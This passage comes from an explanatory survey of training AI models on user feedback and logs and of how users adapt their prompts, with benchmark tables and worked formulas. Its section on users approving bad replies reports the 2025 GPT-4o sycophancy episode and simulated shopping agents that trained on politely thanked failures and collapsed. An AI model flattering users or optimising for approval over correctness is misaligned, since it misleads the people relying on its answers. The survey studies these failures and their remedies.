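| SPIN, about 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Iterative DPO, about 4,000 examples | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 examples | 51.1 | 57.6 |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 complaints | 51.7 | 58.3 |
| DRIFT on UltraFeedback | 50.3 | 59.3 |

DRIFT outperformed both of the other methods. Over five rounds, the smaller model's score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. SPIN made the models much worse. Wang, Li and colleagues think this happened because its fixed set of praised replies became outdated. Those replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, and some may have been worse than what Qwen2.5 could already write.

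The last row weakens the case that DRIFT works because it uses real dissatisfaction. UltraFeedback contains no user complaints, only replies that GPT-4 scored lower, yet DRIFT trained the larger model slightly better on it. Pairing a fixed bad reply with a newly generated one seems to matter more than who disliked the bad reply. Real complaints still have the advantage that a deployed service collects them anyway.

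DRIFT's gains on AlpacaEval 2 are also smaller than they first appear. The smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but after correction for length it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. The short opening round on 491 conversations had already brought it to 42.1%. On two safety tests, DRIFT did not make the models more toxic or easier to trick into harmful replies.

### Choosing which complaints to train on

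A developer who trains on every complaint will include some that are mistaken or unusual. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, describe what they call a signal-or-noise dilemma. A complaint that asks for something very different from what the model would have expected may contain a valuable lesson or be nonsense, and the model cannot reliably tell which.

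The UNO method first turns each complaint into rules. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical and ignores its social impact, the rules are to use an accessible style and to emphasise real-world effects. UNO then groups conversations with similar requests and rules. For each group, the model tries to predict the rules from the requests alone.

If the predictions are close, UNO uses DPO to train an adapter for that group. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model without changing its existing ones. UNO keeps the adapter only if its replies beat the original model's often enough in a test based on the rules. If the predictions are far off or the adapter fails the test, UNO instead trains an adapter that criticises drafts. The original model writes a reply, the critic suggests changes and the model revises it. A mistaken complaint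 can then lead the critic to give some bad advice, but it does not directly change how the model writes. UNO sends each new request to the nearest group, or to the original model if the request doesn't resemble any group.

Wang, Su and colleagues tested UNO on MemoryBench, where a simulated user responds to the model's replies. The model trains on those conversations and then answers new requests. The table shows scores for Microsoft's phi-4 model, including those for a version trained with DPO on UNO's pairs but without its groups or critic.

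| Task | Untrained | Plain DPO | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request, long reply | 66.7 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| Short request, short reply | 72.2 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| Long request, long reply | 57.1 | 52.5 | 57.8 |
| Long request, short reply | 46.5 | 32.6 | 52.6 |

Plain DPO made models much worse at long requests. UNO avoided this and improved every score, though sometimes by less than a point. With Qwen3-8B, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 3.9 points. UNO also beat systems that looked up old conversations or stored memories without changing the model's weights. Without the grouping, Qwen's score for short requests with long replies fell from 77.1 to 71.0, below the 74.4 it had scored with no training. The extra drafting makes replies take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

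In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) select feedback within each message, because one message can contain several kinds. Their method, SLIFT, splits the message into parts and compares each part with the original request. Let $\mathcal{V}(x)$ be the set of all replies that fully satisfy request $x$, and $\mathcal{V}(x;c)$ the set of those that also satisfy comment $c$.

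- If the two sets are the same, the comment is a "Fix", because every good reply would already have satisfied it. Tom's complaint about the ending is a Fix.
- If $\mathcal{V}(x;c)$ is smaller but not empty, the comment is a "Spec", an optional refinement. Tom might ask for a comparison with a film he likes.
- Anything else is "Null", such as a question about Saturday's opening hours.

In real conversations from WildChat, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the parts of users' follow-up messages as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. By that count, only about a fifth of what users write after a reply should change a model's default behavior.

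SLIFT trains one adapter on the Fix parts to write as the original model would if it were given the correction. A second term in the loss keeps this adapter close to the original model in other respects. Another adapter takes each finished reply and either leaves it alone or suggests an optional refinement. Null parts have no effect on training.

SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average on MemoryBench from 49.2 to 55.9, while DPO lowered it to 47.8 and ordinary training on the preferred replies to 48.6. SLIFT also raised Ministral3-14B's average from 49.8 to 53.2. These averages are not comparable with UNO's scores, which were calculated separately.

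Training on 15,000 examples of real feedback helped less than training on feedback from simulated users. Ministral gained 3.8 points on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Its win rate against the original replies in held-out conversations rose by only about one point. Lower-quality feedback may be one reason. Another model rated the feedback as relevant, specific and possible to act on in 97% of the simulated tasks but 50% of the real ones. Tests with simulated users therefore probably overstate what a developer can get from a real log.

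SLIFT also provides some evidence that models learn to add things nobody asked for. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained the Fix and Spec parts into the same adapter, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 67.6. When they removed examples of replies to leave alone from the refining adapter's training data, the score fell to 57.6, about eight points below the untrained model.

None of these studies followed up with the people who had complained. They relied mainly on automated judges and benchmarks, and those that used WildChat had data from users who are not typical of chatbot users.

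### Live training at Cursor

A developer can also score each reply on its own, instead of comparing replies in pairs, and train the model to earn high scores. The scores can come from a reward model, which predicts how satisfied a user would be with a reply. *WildReward* (2026) trained one on 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat, and it worked better when the feedback came from more users. A product with enough traffic can instead base the scores directly on what its users do.

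Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer works, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning*. Many of its suggestions were unwanted and interrupted programmers.

One way to show users fewer bad suggestions is to put a filter in front of the model. GitHub's Copilot did this in 2022. The filter computed a score from 11 clues, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed the model so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

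It used a policy gradient method, which makes an output more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose the reward is 0.7 for an accepted suggestion, −0.3 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for a suggestion is $0.7p - 0.3(1-p) = p - 0.3$. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 30%.

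This calculation works only if users are reacting to the current model's suggestions. Once the model changes, the old reactions are to suggestions it may no longer make, so Cursor releases new versions often and collects fresh reactions to each. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* gives the same reason for the five-hour cycle that Cursor now uses for its Composer model.

Plushcap's *Online RL for Cursor Tab* reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If those figures are relative to the old model and people's work was otherwise the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$. Programmers would have gotten about as much help with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement. The accepted code was not necessarily better, since someone can accept a suggestion and find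 a bug in it a week later.

### When users approve of bad replies

The same problem affects every method that rewards approval. A user can like a reply that is wrong, harmful or merely flattering, and training will then make the model produce more replies like it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case. The company trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For an April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

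OpenAI had reason to expect the new signal to help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

An invented example shows how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If popularity makes up 20% of the total reward and quality the rest, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If popularity makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

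OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery among those it used to approve a release, and it chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. The trial was hardly an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had been used in training.

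Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when a model keeps learning from such mistakes. In a simulated online shop, small Qwen3 models each handled 30 shopping requests a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp repeated this with different judges and tested the models on separate requests, scoring them from 0 to 100 by how well their purchases matched what the shopper wanted.

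The score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there when the judge had access to the true outcome. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Giving the model the shopper's reaction did not prevent the decline. In year-long runs, that version's score peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5.

Kongsilp then used a second model, which was not trained during the runs, to judge attempts from the shopper's reaction. This worked fairly well with shoppers who reacted bluntly. With more lifelike shoppers, three of the five runs collapsed to between 0 and 3 after one night. In one of the attempts behind the collapse, a shopper wanted loafers for under $60 and the model bought nothing. The shopper gave up politely, saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave the failed attempt its top score, and the model trained on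 it.

A few bad examples could do this because there were so few good ones. In the 20 runs that used this kind of judge, each model trained on at most six attempts the first night. In seven runs, those attempts included a failed one, and six of the seven runs ended the two weeks at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never had an accepted attempt to train on.

The collapse was narrower than it sounds, because the models had learned little beyond completing a purchase within the 15 steps allowed, and the collapsed ones had stopped buying. The shoppers and the models were also much simpler than those in a real service.

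Interpreting users' reactions more accurately cannot help when users don't know whether the task succeeded. In a second test, Kongsilp's models handled airline and retail customers who could not see the company's database. Customers often sincerely thanked the model after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The judge understood the thanks correctly, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded.

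After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. It still fell, to 13%, when the judge knew the true outcomes, possibly because about three-quarters of the successes the model trained on were airline tasks. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clear on airline tasks alone, where the success rate was 2%, compared with 35% when the judge knew the true outcomes.

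### Remedies and their measured effects

For its shopping test, Kongsilp changed the judge to check first whether the shopper had given a clear verdict on the result. The share of give-ups and polite complaints that the judge counted as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. The share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%. These figures are probably optimistic, because Kongsilp designed the new judge after seeing the old one fail and tested it on reactions from the same simulated shoppers.

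With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 that the model reached when the judge was given the true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge was given the outcomes. Having so few attempts to learn from may explain the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this by limiting a judge that was given the outcomes to two accepted attempts a day.

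Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. A later action, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, could also reveal that the assistant had failed, even if the user had thanked it. A developer would have to wait for that evidence, and Kongsilp has not tested whether training on it works.

OpenAI responded mostly by changing how it approves releases. It promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and block a release over behavioural faults even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

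OpenAI removed the faulty update by restoring the old model. It published both accounts within days, too early to measure whether the other changes would prevent a repeat. Long-term satisfaction may be a better guide than a thumbs-up, since someone who enjoys a flattering reply may later regret acting on it. But a user who never discovers that the reply was wrong can stay satisfied.

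## How people reword requests after a failure or a new model

A user who gets a bad reply can change the next request within seconds. Prompt adaptation is any change in how people write requests in response to a model's behavior. The planners who used TQA usually found a wording that worked within three attempts, but the system made it fairly obvious when a query had failed. Current models nearly always return something, and a log of reworded requests does not show whether the new wording helped. Much of the best evidence comes from image generators, because people often make several attempts at the same picture and researchers can compare the results.

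### What changes from one attempt to the next

*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) studied Midjourney, an image generator that people used through a public chat server. A user types a description, Midjourney returns four images, and the user can ask for a larger version of any of them. The researchers treated that request as a sign of satisfaction. Their cleaned dataset had about 170,000 English prompts, written by 30,000 users in early 2023.

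Software sorted the prompts into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one user's attempts at a single image. In one thread, a user asked for a logo of a walking tiger, added a white background, changed "walking" to running, and finally asked for the tiger to be jumping with its mouth open.

The table compares prompts that led to a request for a larger image with those that did not. "Magic words" are terms such as "8K" and "highly detailed" that add nothing to the scene but that users believe improve the image. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the wording, so a lower figure means more predictable text.

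| Average | User enlarged an image | User did not |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Magic words, as a share of all words | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Repeated words, relative to length | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |

In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, users' wording gradually moved towards the traits in the middle column. Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations, and both may be true. Users may notice a detail missing from an image and add it to the prompt, making it longer. They may also learn which wording the model handles well. The rise in magic words supports the second explanation, because it was larger than added length alone would explain.

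The fall in perplexity is weaker evidence, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity and the measurements came from GPT-2, an old language model that plays no part in generating Midjourney's images. The differences are also small. A classifier that saw only the prompt could tell whether the user had enlarged an image 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Few people persisted for long. The average thread had 1.58 prompts, and only 0.6% of threads reached ten.

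Even a small drift could matter to a developer who trains on these logs. If the next model is trained on the images people enlarged and the prompts that produced them, it learns wording that people adopted to suit the previous model. The library would make a similar mistake if it concluded from Marta's three-word questions that she likes to write that way.

### An experiment with randomly assigned models

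Comparing logged prompts from users of an older and a newer model cannot show how the model affected the prompts, because the two groups of users may differ. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, avoided this problem by assigning models at random. Their two online experiments had 3,750 participants, who wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. One group used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, another used its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, and a third used DALL-E 3 with software that rewrote their prompts. The researchers did not tell participants which version they had.

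In the copying task, each participant saw one of 15 target images and tried to reproduce it. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The models did not retain earlier prompts, so every prompt had to describe the whole image.

The same prompt can produce a different image each time, so the researchers generated ten images from each prompt. They used CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors, to measure how similar each image was to the target, and averaged the ten scores. The DALL-E 3 group's images were closer to the target by 0.0164, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

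The DALL-E 3 group also wrote prompts 24% longer than the DALL-E 2 group's, and the gap widened over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of both groups' words, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding. The DALL-E 3 group kept more of their previous prompt each time, while the DALL-E 2 group more often started over. The groups differed only in the model they used, so apart from chance, the model must have caused these differences.

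A better model could have made people put in less effort. Jahani and colleagues describe the quality of an image with the formula $1 - e^{-\theta s x}$, where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $s$ the user's skill and $x$ the user's effort. If each unit of effort costs $k$, the best amount of effort is

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\theta s}\ln\frac{\theta s}{k}$$

With $s = 1$ and $k = 0.01$, doubling the capability from 0.5 to 1 reduces the optimal effort from 7.8 to 4.6, because a more capable model requires less help. In this formula, effort rises with capability only when effort is burdensome, and the paper assumes that the burden is small. If longer prompts reflect more effort, participants did the opposite of what the formula implies. The bonus may have encouraged them to use whatever extra precision the model allowed.

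Nobody in the experiment switched models. The experiment shows what people learn about an unfamiliar model in less than half an hour, but someone with a year of DALL-E 2 habits might adapt to DALL-E 3 more slowly.

### Replaying prompts on the other model

To find out how much the prompts contributed to the better images, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models:

1. They ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 2 again, in case the model had changed since the experiment.
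2. They ran the same prompts on DALL-E 3. Any improvement over step 1 came from the model.
3. They ran the DALL-E 3 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. Any further improvement over step 2 came from the prompts.
4. They ran the DALL-E 3 group's prompts on DALL-E 2, to see whether those prompts would have helped with the old model.

If $Q(m, p)$ is the average quality when model $m$ receives prompts $p$, steps 1 to 3 split the total gain into two parts:

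$$\underbrace{Q(\text{new}, \text{old}) - Q(\text{old}, \text{old})}_{\text{model part}} \; + \; \underbrace{Q(\text{new}, \text{new}) - Q(\text{new}, \text{old})}_{\text{prompting part}}$$

In the copying task, the model accounted for 0.0084 of the gain (51%) and prompting for 0.0079 (48%). The researchers estimated the two parts separately, so they do not add up exactly to the total. In step 4, the newer prompts improved DALL-E 2's images by only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. The extra description seems to have helped only when the model could use it.

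The even split between the model and the prompts depends on which changes first. If the prompts change while people still have the old model, the new prompts account for 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the switch to the new model accounts for the other 88%. Neither order is wrong. About 37% of the gain appears only when both change, and the researchers' order counts all of that as prompting.

The estimate for prompting is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. It is fairly safe to conclude that better prompts helped, but their share of the gain could be much smaller or larger than "about half".

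When a developer tests a new model on requests from last year's log, only the model changes. That makes it a fair test of the model, but it leaves out whatever users would gain by changing their requests. In the copying task, it would have missed about half of the improvement.

Weaker results improved more than strong ones with the newer model, mainly because of the model itself rather than changes in prompts. Jahani and colleagues found no clear sign that the benefit of adapting prompts differed between weaker and stronger results, so that benefit does not seem to have been limited to a few experts.

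### Why wording mattered less for logos

In the second task, participants designed a logo from a short written brief. One brief asked for a logo with a pine tree, hops and barley for a family-owned brewery in Vermont. There was no target to compare the logos with, so GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, compared them in pairs and picked the one that better met the brief. The researchers turned the wins and losses from nearly 21 million comparisons into a score for each logo.

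DALL-E 3 again did better, this time by 0.57 standard deviations, and its users again wrote prompts about 25% longer. But in the replay, the model accounted for 93% of the gain and the prompts for only 7%, and that 7% could be due to chance.

Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of task. When there is one right picture, each correct detail in the prompt brings the result closer to it. A brewery can have many good logos, so describing one more exactly does not necessarily make it better. The form of the instructions may also have mattered, because participants designing a logo could type much of the brief straight into the prompt, while those copying a picture had to describe it in their own words.

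The percentages exaggerate the difference between copying and logos, because the model itself improved the logos so much. Better prompts improved results by about 0.09 standard deviations for copying and 0.04 for logos. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the benefit seems to have been roughly half as large for logos, not a seventh as large as the percentages suggest.

The logo scores also depend on the judgments of one model, GPT-4.1 nano, and a brewery's owners might have chosen differently. The researchers had people compare about 19,000 pairs as a check, but relied on the model because people often disagreed with each other.

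Jahani, Manning and colleagues concluded in *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* that people would keep adapting their prompts to take advantage of better models. Their later logo task supports the prediction that people will adapt, but casts doubt on how much they will gain.

### When software rewrites the prompt

If better wording improves results, software could do the rewording for users. By default, the version of DALL-E 3 that developers use sends each prompt to GPT-4, which rewrites it, usually by adding detail. In each experiment, the third group's prompts were rewritten this way without their knowledge. For the ordinary DALL-E 3 group, the researchers told GPT-4 to leave prompts unchanged, which greatly reduced the rewriting but did not eliminate it.

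In the copying task, the ordinary DALL-E 3 group beat the DALL-E 2 group by 0.0164, but the group with full rewriting beat it by 0.0069. Rewriting therefore removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. In the 2025 version of the paper, Jahani and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed what participants meant. It received the prompt but not the target image, so it could not check its changes against the target.

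Hidden prompt rewriting also makes it harder to learn from a failure. Suppose a participant asks for a plain white mug, and GPT-4 adds steam and morning light to the prompt. The participant sees steam in the image but can't trace it to anything they wrote, and GPT-4 may add it to the next prompt too.

For logos, rewriting made no clear difference. The estimated effect was a 3% improvement, with a 95% range from 6% worse to 12% better. Extra detail can do less harm when there is no particular picture to match.

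Alexa's rewrites, by contrast, came from users' own successful rewording. The DALL-E software elaborated on prompts without any evidence that they needed it.

### Midjourney users before and after an upgrade

Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, studied how established users respond when their usual model changes, which a 25-minute experiment cannot show. The study examined 500 heavy Midjourney users who had written at least 50 prompts in each of four successive versions. The most important change was from version 3 to version 4, released in November 2022. When Lin gave both versions the same prompts, version 4's images matched the descriptions much more closely.

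Lin compared each user's last 50 prompts before the release with their first 50 after it. After the release, users wrote fewer words such as "realistic" and "detailed", because version 4 produced realistic, detailed images by default. They used more words for colours and camera settings, which it interpreted more accurately. Their prompts also read more like ordinary English. For example, "cat, blue shirt, sitting at table" might become "a cat wearing a blue shirt sitting at a table". The average prompt grew from 19.6 words to 22.9, and two-thirds of the added words were content words rather than words like "a" or "the".

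Some habits that suited version 3 were therefore no longer needed in version 4. Yet version 4 was the default when Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected their prompts, and people were still adding magic words from one prompt to the next. Users may need "detailed" less often but still try it when an image disappoints them.

Lin also ran prompts from each version on the other. Lin took the last prompt from 1,000 sessions in each version and paired each old prompt with a similar new one, such as two prompts about robots. GPT-4o described the resulting images, and another model turned the descriptions into vectors. Lin then measured how far changing only the model, or only the prompt, moved the description from that of the old image towards that of the new one.

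The table sets the results beside the equivalent three-part split of the figures from Jahani and colleagues.

| Comparison | Model alone | Prompts alone | Only when both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a picture, DALL-E 2 to 3 | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| Designing a logo, DALL-E 2 to 3 | 93% | −2% | 9% |
| Midjourney, version 3 to 4 | 20% | 73% | 7% |

Lin's row measures how much the content of the images changed, while the DALL-E rows measure quality, so Lin's 73% doesn't show that better prompts produced most of the improvement. The paired prompts also came from different sessions. If the old prompt asked for a robot in a city and the new one asked for a robot in a forest, the trees count as an effect of the prompt, even if nobody adapted.

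One check for this would be to pair similar prompts from version 3 with each other. The model would be the same throughout, so any change in the images would come from differences in what people wanted and from the model's randomness. Subtracting this baseline would give a better estimate of adaptation.

The changes in vocabulary are more convincing because they were found by comparing the same users before and after the release, and they fit known differences between the versions. But the comparison only includes people who stayed through four versions, so anyone who disliked version 4 and left is missing.

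### How much it helps to learn from each image

Within a session, Midjourney users tended to make big changes to their prompts first and small ones later. In one of Lin's examples, a user asked for a book cover on a rainy beach, then put the book in the sand and removed the rain, then added an hourglass, and finally made the hourglass small.

Lin describes this as a search in which each image changes what the user expects from similar prompts. If the user tries prompt $j$ and gets an image of quality $u_j$, the expected quality $\mu$ of another prompt $i$ becomes

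$$\mu'_i = \mu_i + \frac{\kappa_{ij}\,(u_j - \mu_j)}{\kappa_{jj} + \sigma^2}$$

where $\kappa_{ij}$ is larger for more similar prompts and $\sigma^2$ measures how much images from the same prompt vary. Suppose a user expects a quality of 5 from every prompt, but the first image scores only 2. With $\kappa_{jj} = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 2$, a close variant with $\kappa_{ij} = 3$ falls to 3.5, while a more distant idea with $\kappa_{ij} = 0.5$ falls only to 4.75. The user should try the distant idea next. The search ends when no remaining prompt seems worth the trouble of trying.

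Lin fitted this model to sessions about landscapes and then simulated users who learned nothing about one prompt from the result of another. In the example, both alternatives would stay at 5, and the user would work through a fixed list. These simulated users needed 313% more prompts, or about four times as many, to reach the real user's final prompt.

That figure probably overstates the benefit of learning. The real users arrived at their final prompts by reacting to the images from earlier ones. Someone working from a fixed list might have been happy with a different image and stopped earlier, but in the simulation, only the real user's last prompt counts as success.

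### How few people use deliberate techniques

People can adapt without knowing any prompting techniques. In *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a nationally representative sample of 937 American adults used ChatGPT to find information on science, health and policy. Only 19.1% used any of the prompting strategies the researchers looked for, and those who did were more likely to be well educated and to lean Democratic.

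Xue and colleagues used ChatGPT's prompting guidelines to help list eight strategies, then had ChatGPT look for them in 4,154 prompts. Its labels agreed well with human ones overall. People asked for sources in 1.6% of prompts and specified a style in 1.3%. In 2.1%, they gave background information, such as a remark that their friends had been discussing the health effects of artificial sweeteners.

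The other 81% may still have written adequate prompts, since a plain question is often enough when someone wants information. Trying different words after a poor answer would not by itself count as one of these strategies, but it is still a way of adapting, as when Marta replaced "Portugal" with "abroad". The participants in the copying task were ordinary members of an online research panel, and they wrote more detailed prompts without being told to. However, they had to make ten attempts and could triple their pay by doing well, while most people asking a chatbot a question have no such requirement or incentive.

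### From images to text

Users can learn more easily from a bad picture than from a bad answer. A participant copying an image can compare the result with the target and see what is wrong, but someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to reword the request. Users of text models should therefore adapt best when they can check the result, for instance by running a program. An email to a colleague, like a logo, has no single target to compare against, since many different drafts would do.

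Chatbots keep earlier messages in context, so a user can just type "SHORTER", whereas an image generator without memory would need a complete new prompt. People may therefore get better at follow-up instructions but not at first requests, and a study that measures only the length of first requests would not detect this.

The size of these effects may not carry over to current models. The image generators in these studies date from 2022 and 2023, when users had more to gain from learning a model's quirks. People may gain less from rewording requests to a current model that understands plain English, though they may also attempt harder tasks with it. Chatbot users did start exploring again after a move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but that doesn't show that they got better results.

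A replay experiment would be harder to run with text. Researchers could randomly assign people to an old or a new chatbot and run each group's first messages on both. They could not simply replay later messages, because each one responds to a reply that the other chatbot might never have given. If a user asked the old chatbot to add a missing chart label, that request would make no sense to a new chatbot that had already included it. Researchers could compare only the first messages of later conversations, after people have had time to learn, or ask participants to write one complete prompt at the end of each task. Either method would measure what people had learned about making a request, but not how well they steer a conversation.

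## Whether individual users improve over months

People copying a picture adjusted their prompts to the model within 25 minutes. It is harder to establish whether people keep improving over months of using a chatbot. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree, but they made different comparisons. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared different users of its chatbot Claude in the same week and found that those who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded more often than newer users. Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024 and found that they barely changed.

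### Success rates of newer and older Claude users

Anthropic split conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 by how long ago the user had signed up. High-tenure users had joined at least six months earlier, and everyone else counted as low-tenure. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, high-tenure users succeeded in 73.1% of their conversations and low-tenure users in 66.7%, a relative difference of about 10%.

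The two groups also used Claude for different things, so Anthropic ran three regressions to see how much of the gap other differences could explain. The fullest has roughly this form:

$$\text{success}_i = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{tenure}_i + \text{task}_i + \text{controls}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\text{success}_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $\text{tenure}_i$ is 1 for a high-tenure user and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ is the gap between the two groups. The task term gives each narrowly defined task its own baseline success rate, and $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything the regression leaves out.

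| Regression | What it allows for | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure only | Nothing | About 5 points |
| With tasks | The task | About 3 points |
| Full controls | The task, the Claude model, the kind of use and the country | About 4 points |

To illustrate the task term, suppose people ask Claude only for recipes and spreadsheets. New users succeed with 80% of recipes and 60% of spreadsheets, and experienced users do 3 percentage points better at each. New users divide their conversations evenly between the two, while experienced users ask for recipes 60% of the time. Overall, new users succeed 70% of the time and experienced users 75%. The raw gap is 5 points, but 2 of those points come from experienced users' choice of tasks.

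Anthropic's real categories are much narrower than these. One covers financial analysis, valuation and modelling of specific companies. Experienced users have a 3-point advantage within such categories, so easier kinds of task don't fully explain their success.

The full controls widen the gap slightly. One possible reason is that high-tenure users are 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, where success may be less common. In November 2025, Claude rated 61% of software requests as successful, compared with 78% of requests for help with everyday personal tasks.

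### Claude as the judge of success

Claude read each conversation and judged whether the user had succeeded; the users themselves were not asked. Anthropic (2026) had introduced this measure two months earlier in *Economic primitives*. To check it, the company compared Claude's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, which staff could read because the users had submitted feedback on them. Claude's labels matched the human ratings better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked a more detailed one. Anthropic calls its measures directionally accurate but warns against treating any of them as exact.

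Random mistakes would make the gap look smaller. If Claude mislabelled 20% of conversations in both groups, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 3. Mistakes that favour one group are a bigger problem because they can create a gap. A request for "a 100-word version that keeps the date" gives Claude a clearer standard for judging the reply than a request for "something nicer", so Claude might give experienced users more credit for equally useful replies if their requests are more specific.

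The results also depend on how the question put to the judge is worded. In a 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could cause conversations to be sorted into misleading categories. These errors were hard to catch because the researchers could not read the conversations.

High-tenure users behave differently, which suggests how they might be getting better results. According to PPC Land's figures from the March report, they were 8.7 points less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction and 3.6 points more likely to work on a result over several messages. Working over several messages gives them more chances to reach a good result. But they may have learned these habits through practice, or the kind of people who signed up early may already have had them.

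### Averages that change when nobody does

A cohort effect is a difference between people who joined at different times that learning did not cause. Suppose 100 early users write sentences of 10 words, and 100 people who join later write sentences of 15 words:

| | Early users | Later users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10 words | Not yet joined | 10 words |
| September | 10 words | 15 words | 12.5 words |

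The average sentence length has grown by a quarter, though no user has changed how they write. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that users had learned to write fuller requests.

A cohort effect could make Anthropic's early users look better, because people who signed up early may be more technical than those who came later. Tasks whose users have the longest average tenure include AI research and revising manuscripts, while those with the shortest include writing haikus and checking sports scores. PPC Land notes that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising brought in many first-time users around the time of the sample. Personal conversations rose from 35% of the total in November to 42% in February.

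Further controls for task or country cannot solve this problem, because all the conversations in Anthropic's sample took place in one week. A user's tenure is the time between signing up and the conversation, so the users with the longest tenure are also the ones who joined first. The sample therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of six months of practice from differences between people who joined six months ago and people who joined later.

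Survivorship bias can also produce a gap. Suppose 100 people sign up on the same day. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. Over six months, 10 of the more successful users and 30 of the less successful ones leave. The 60 who remain succeed 73.3% of the time on average. The average has risen 3.3 points, about what Anthropic found within tasks, even though no individual improved.

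Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It could not observe people who had signed up a year earlier and since stopped using Claude. The company says the results are consistent with learning by doing, and it expects more data to help it separate learning from the other explanations.

Comparisons between years have a similar difficulty. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were less polite and more fragmentary, and the share that left the system to infer what the user wanted it to do rose by 14.9 percentage points. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have updated their idea of how much the system can work out for itself. That may be right, but the people who shared prompts in 2025 may differ from those who did in 2023, or may have chosen different kinds of conversation to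 share.

### The same Copilot users over six months

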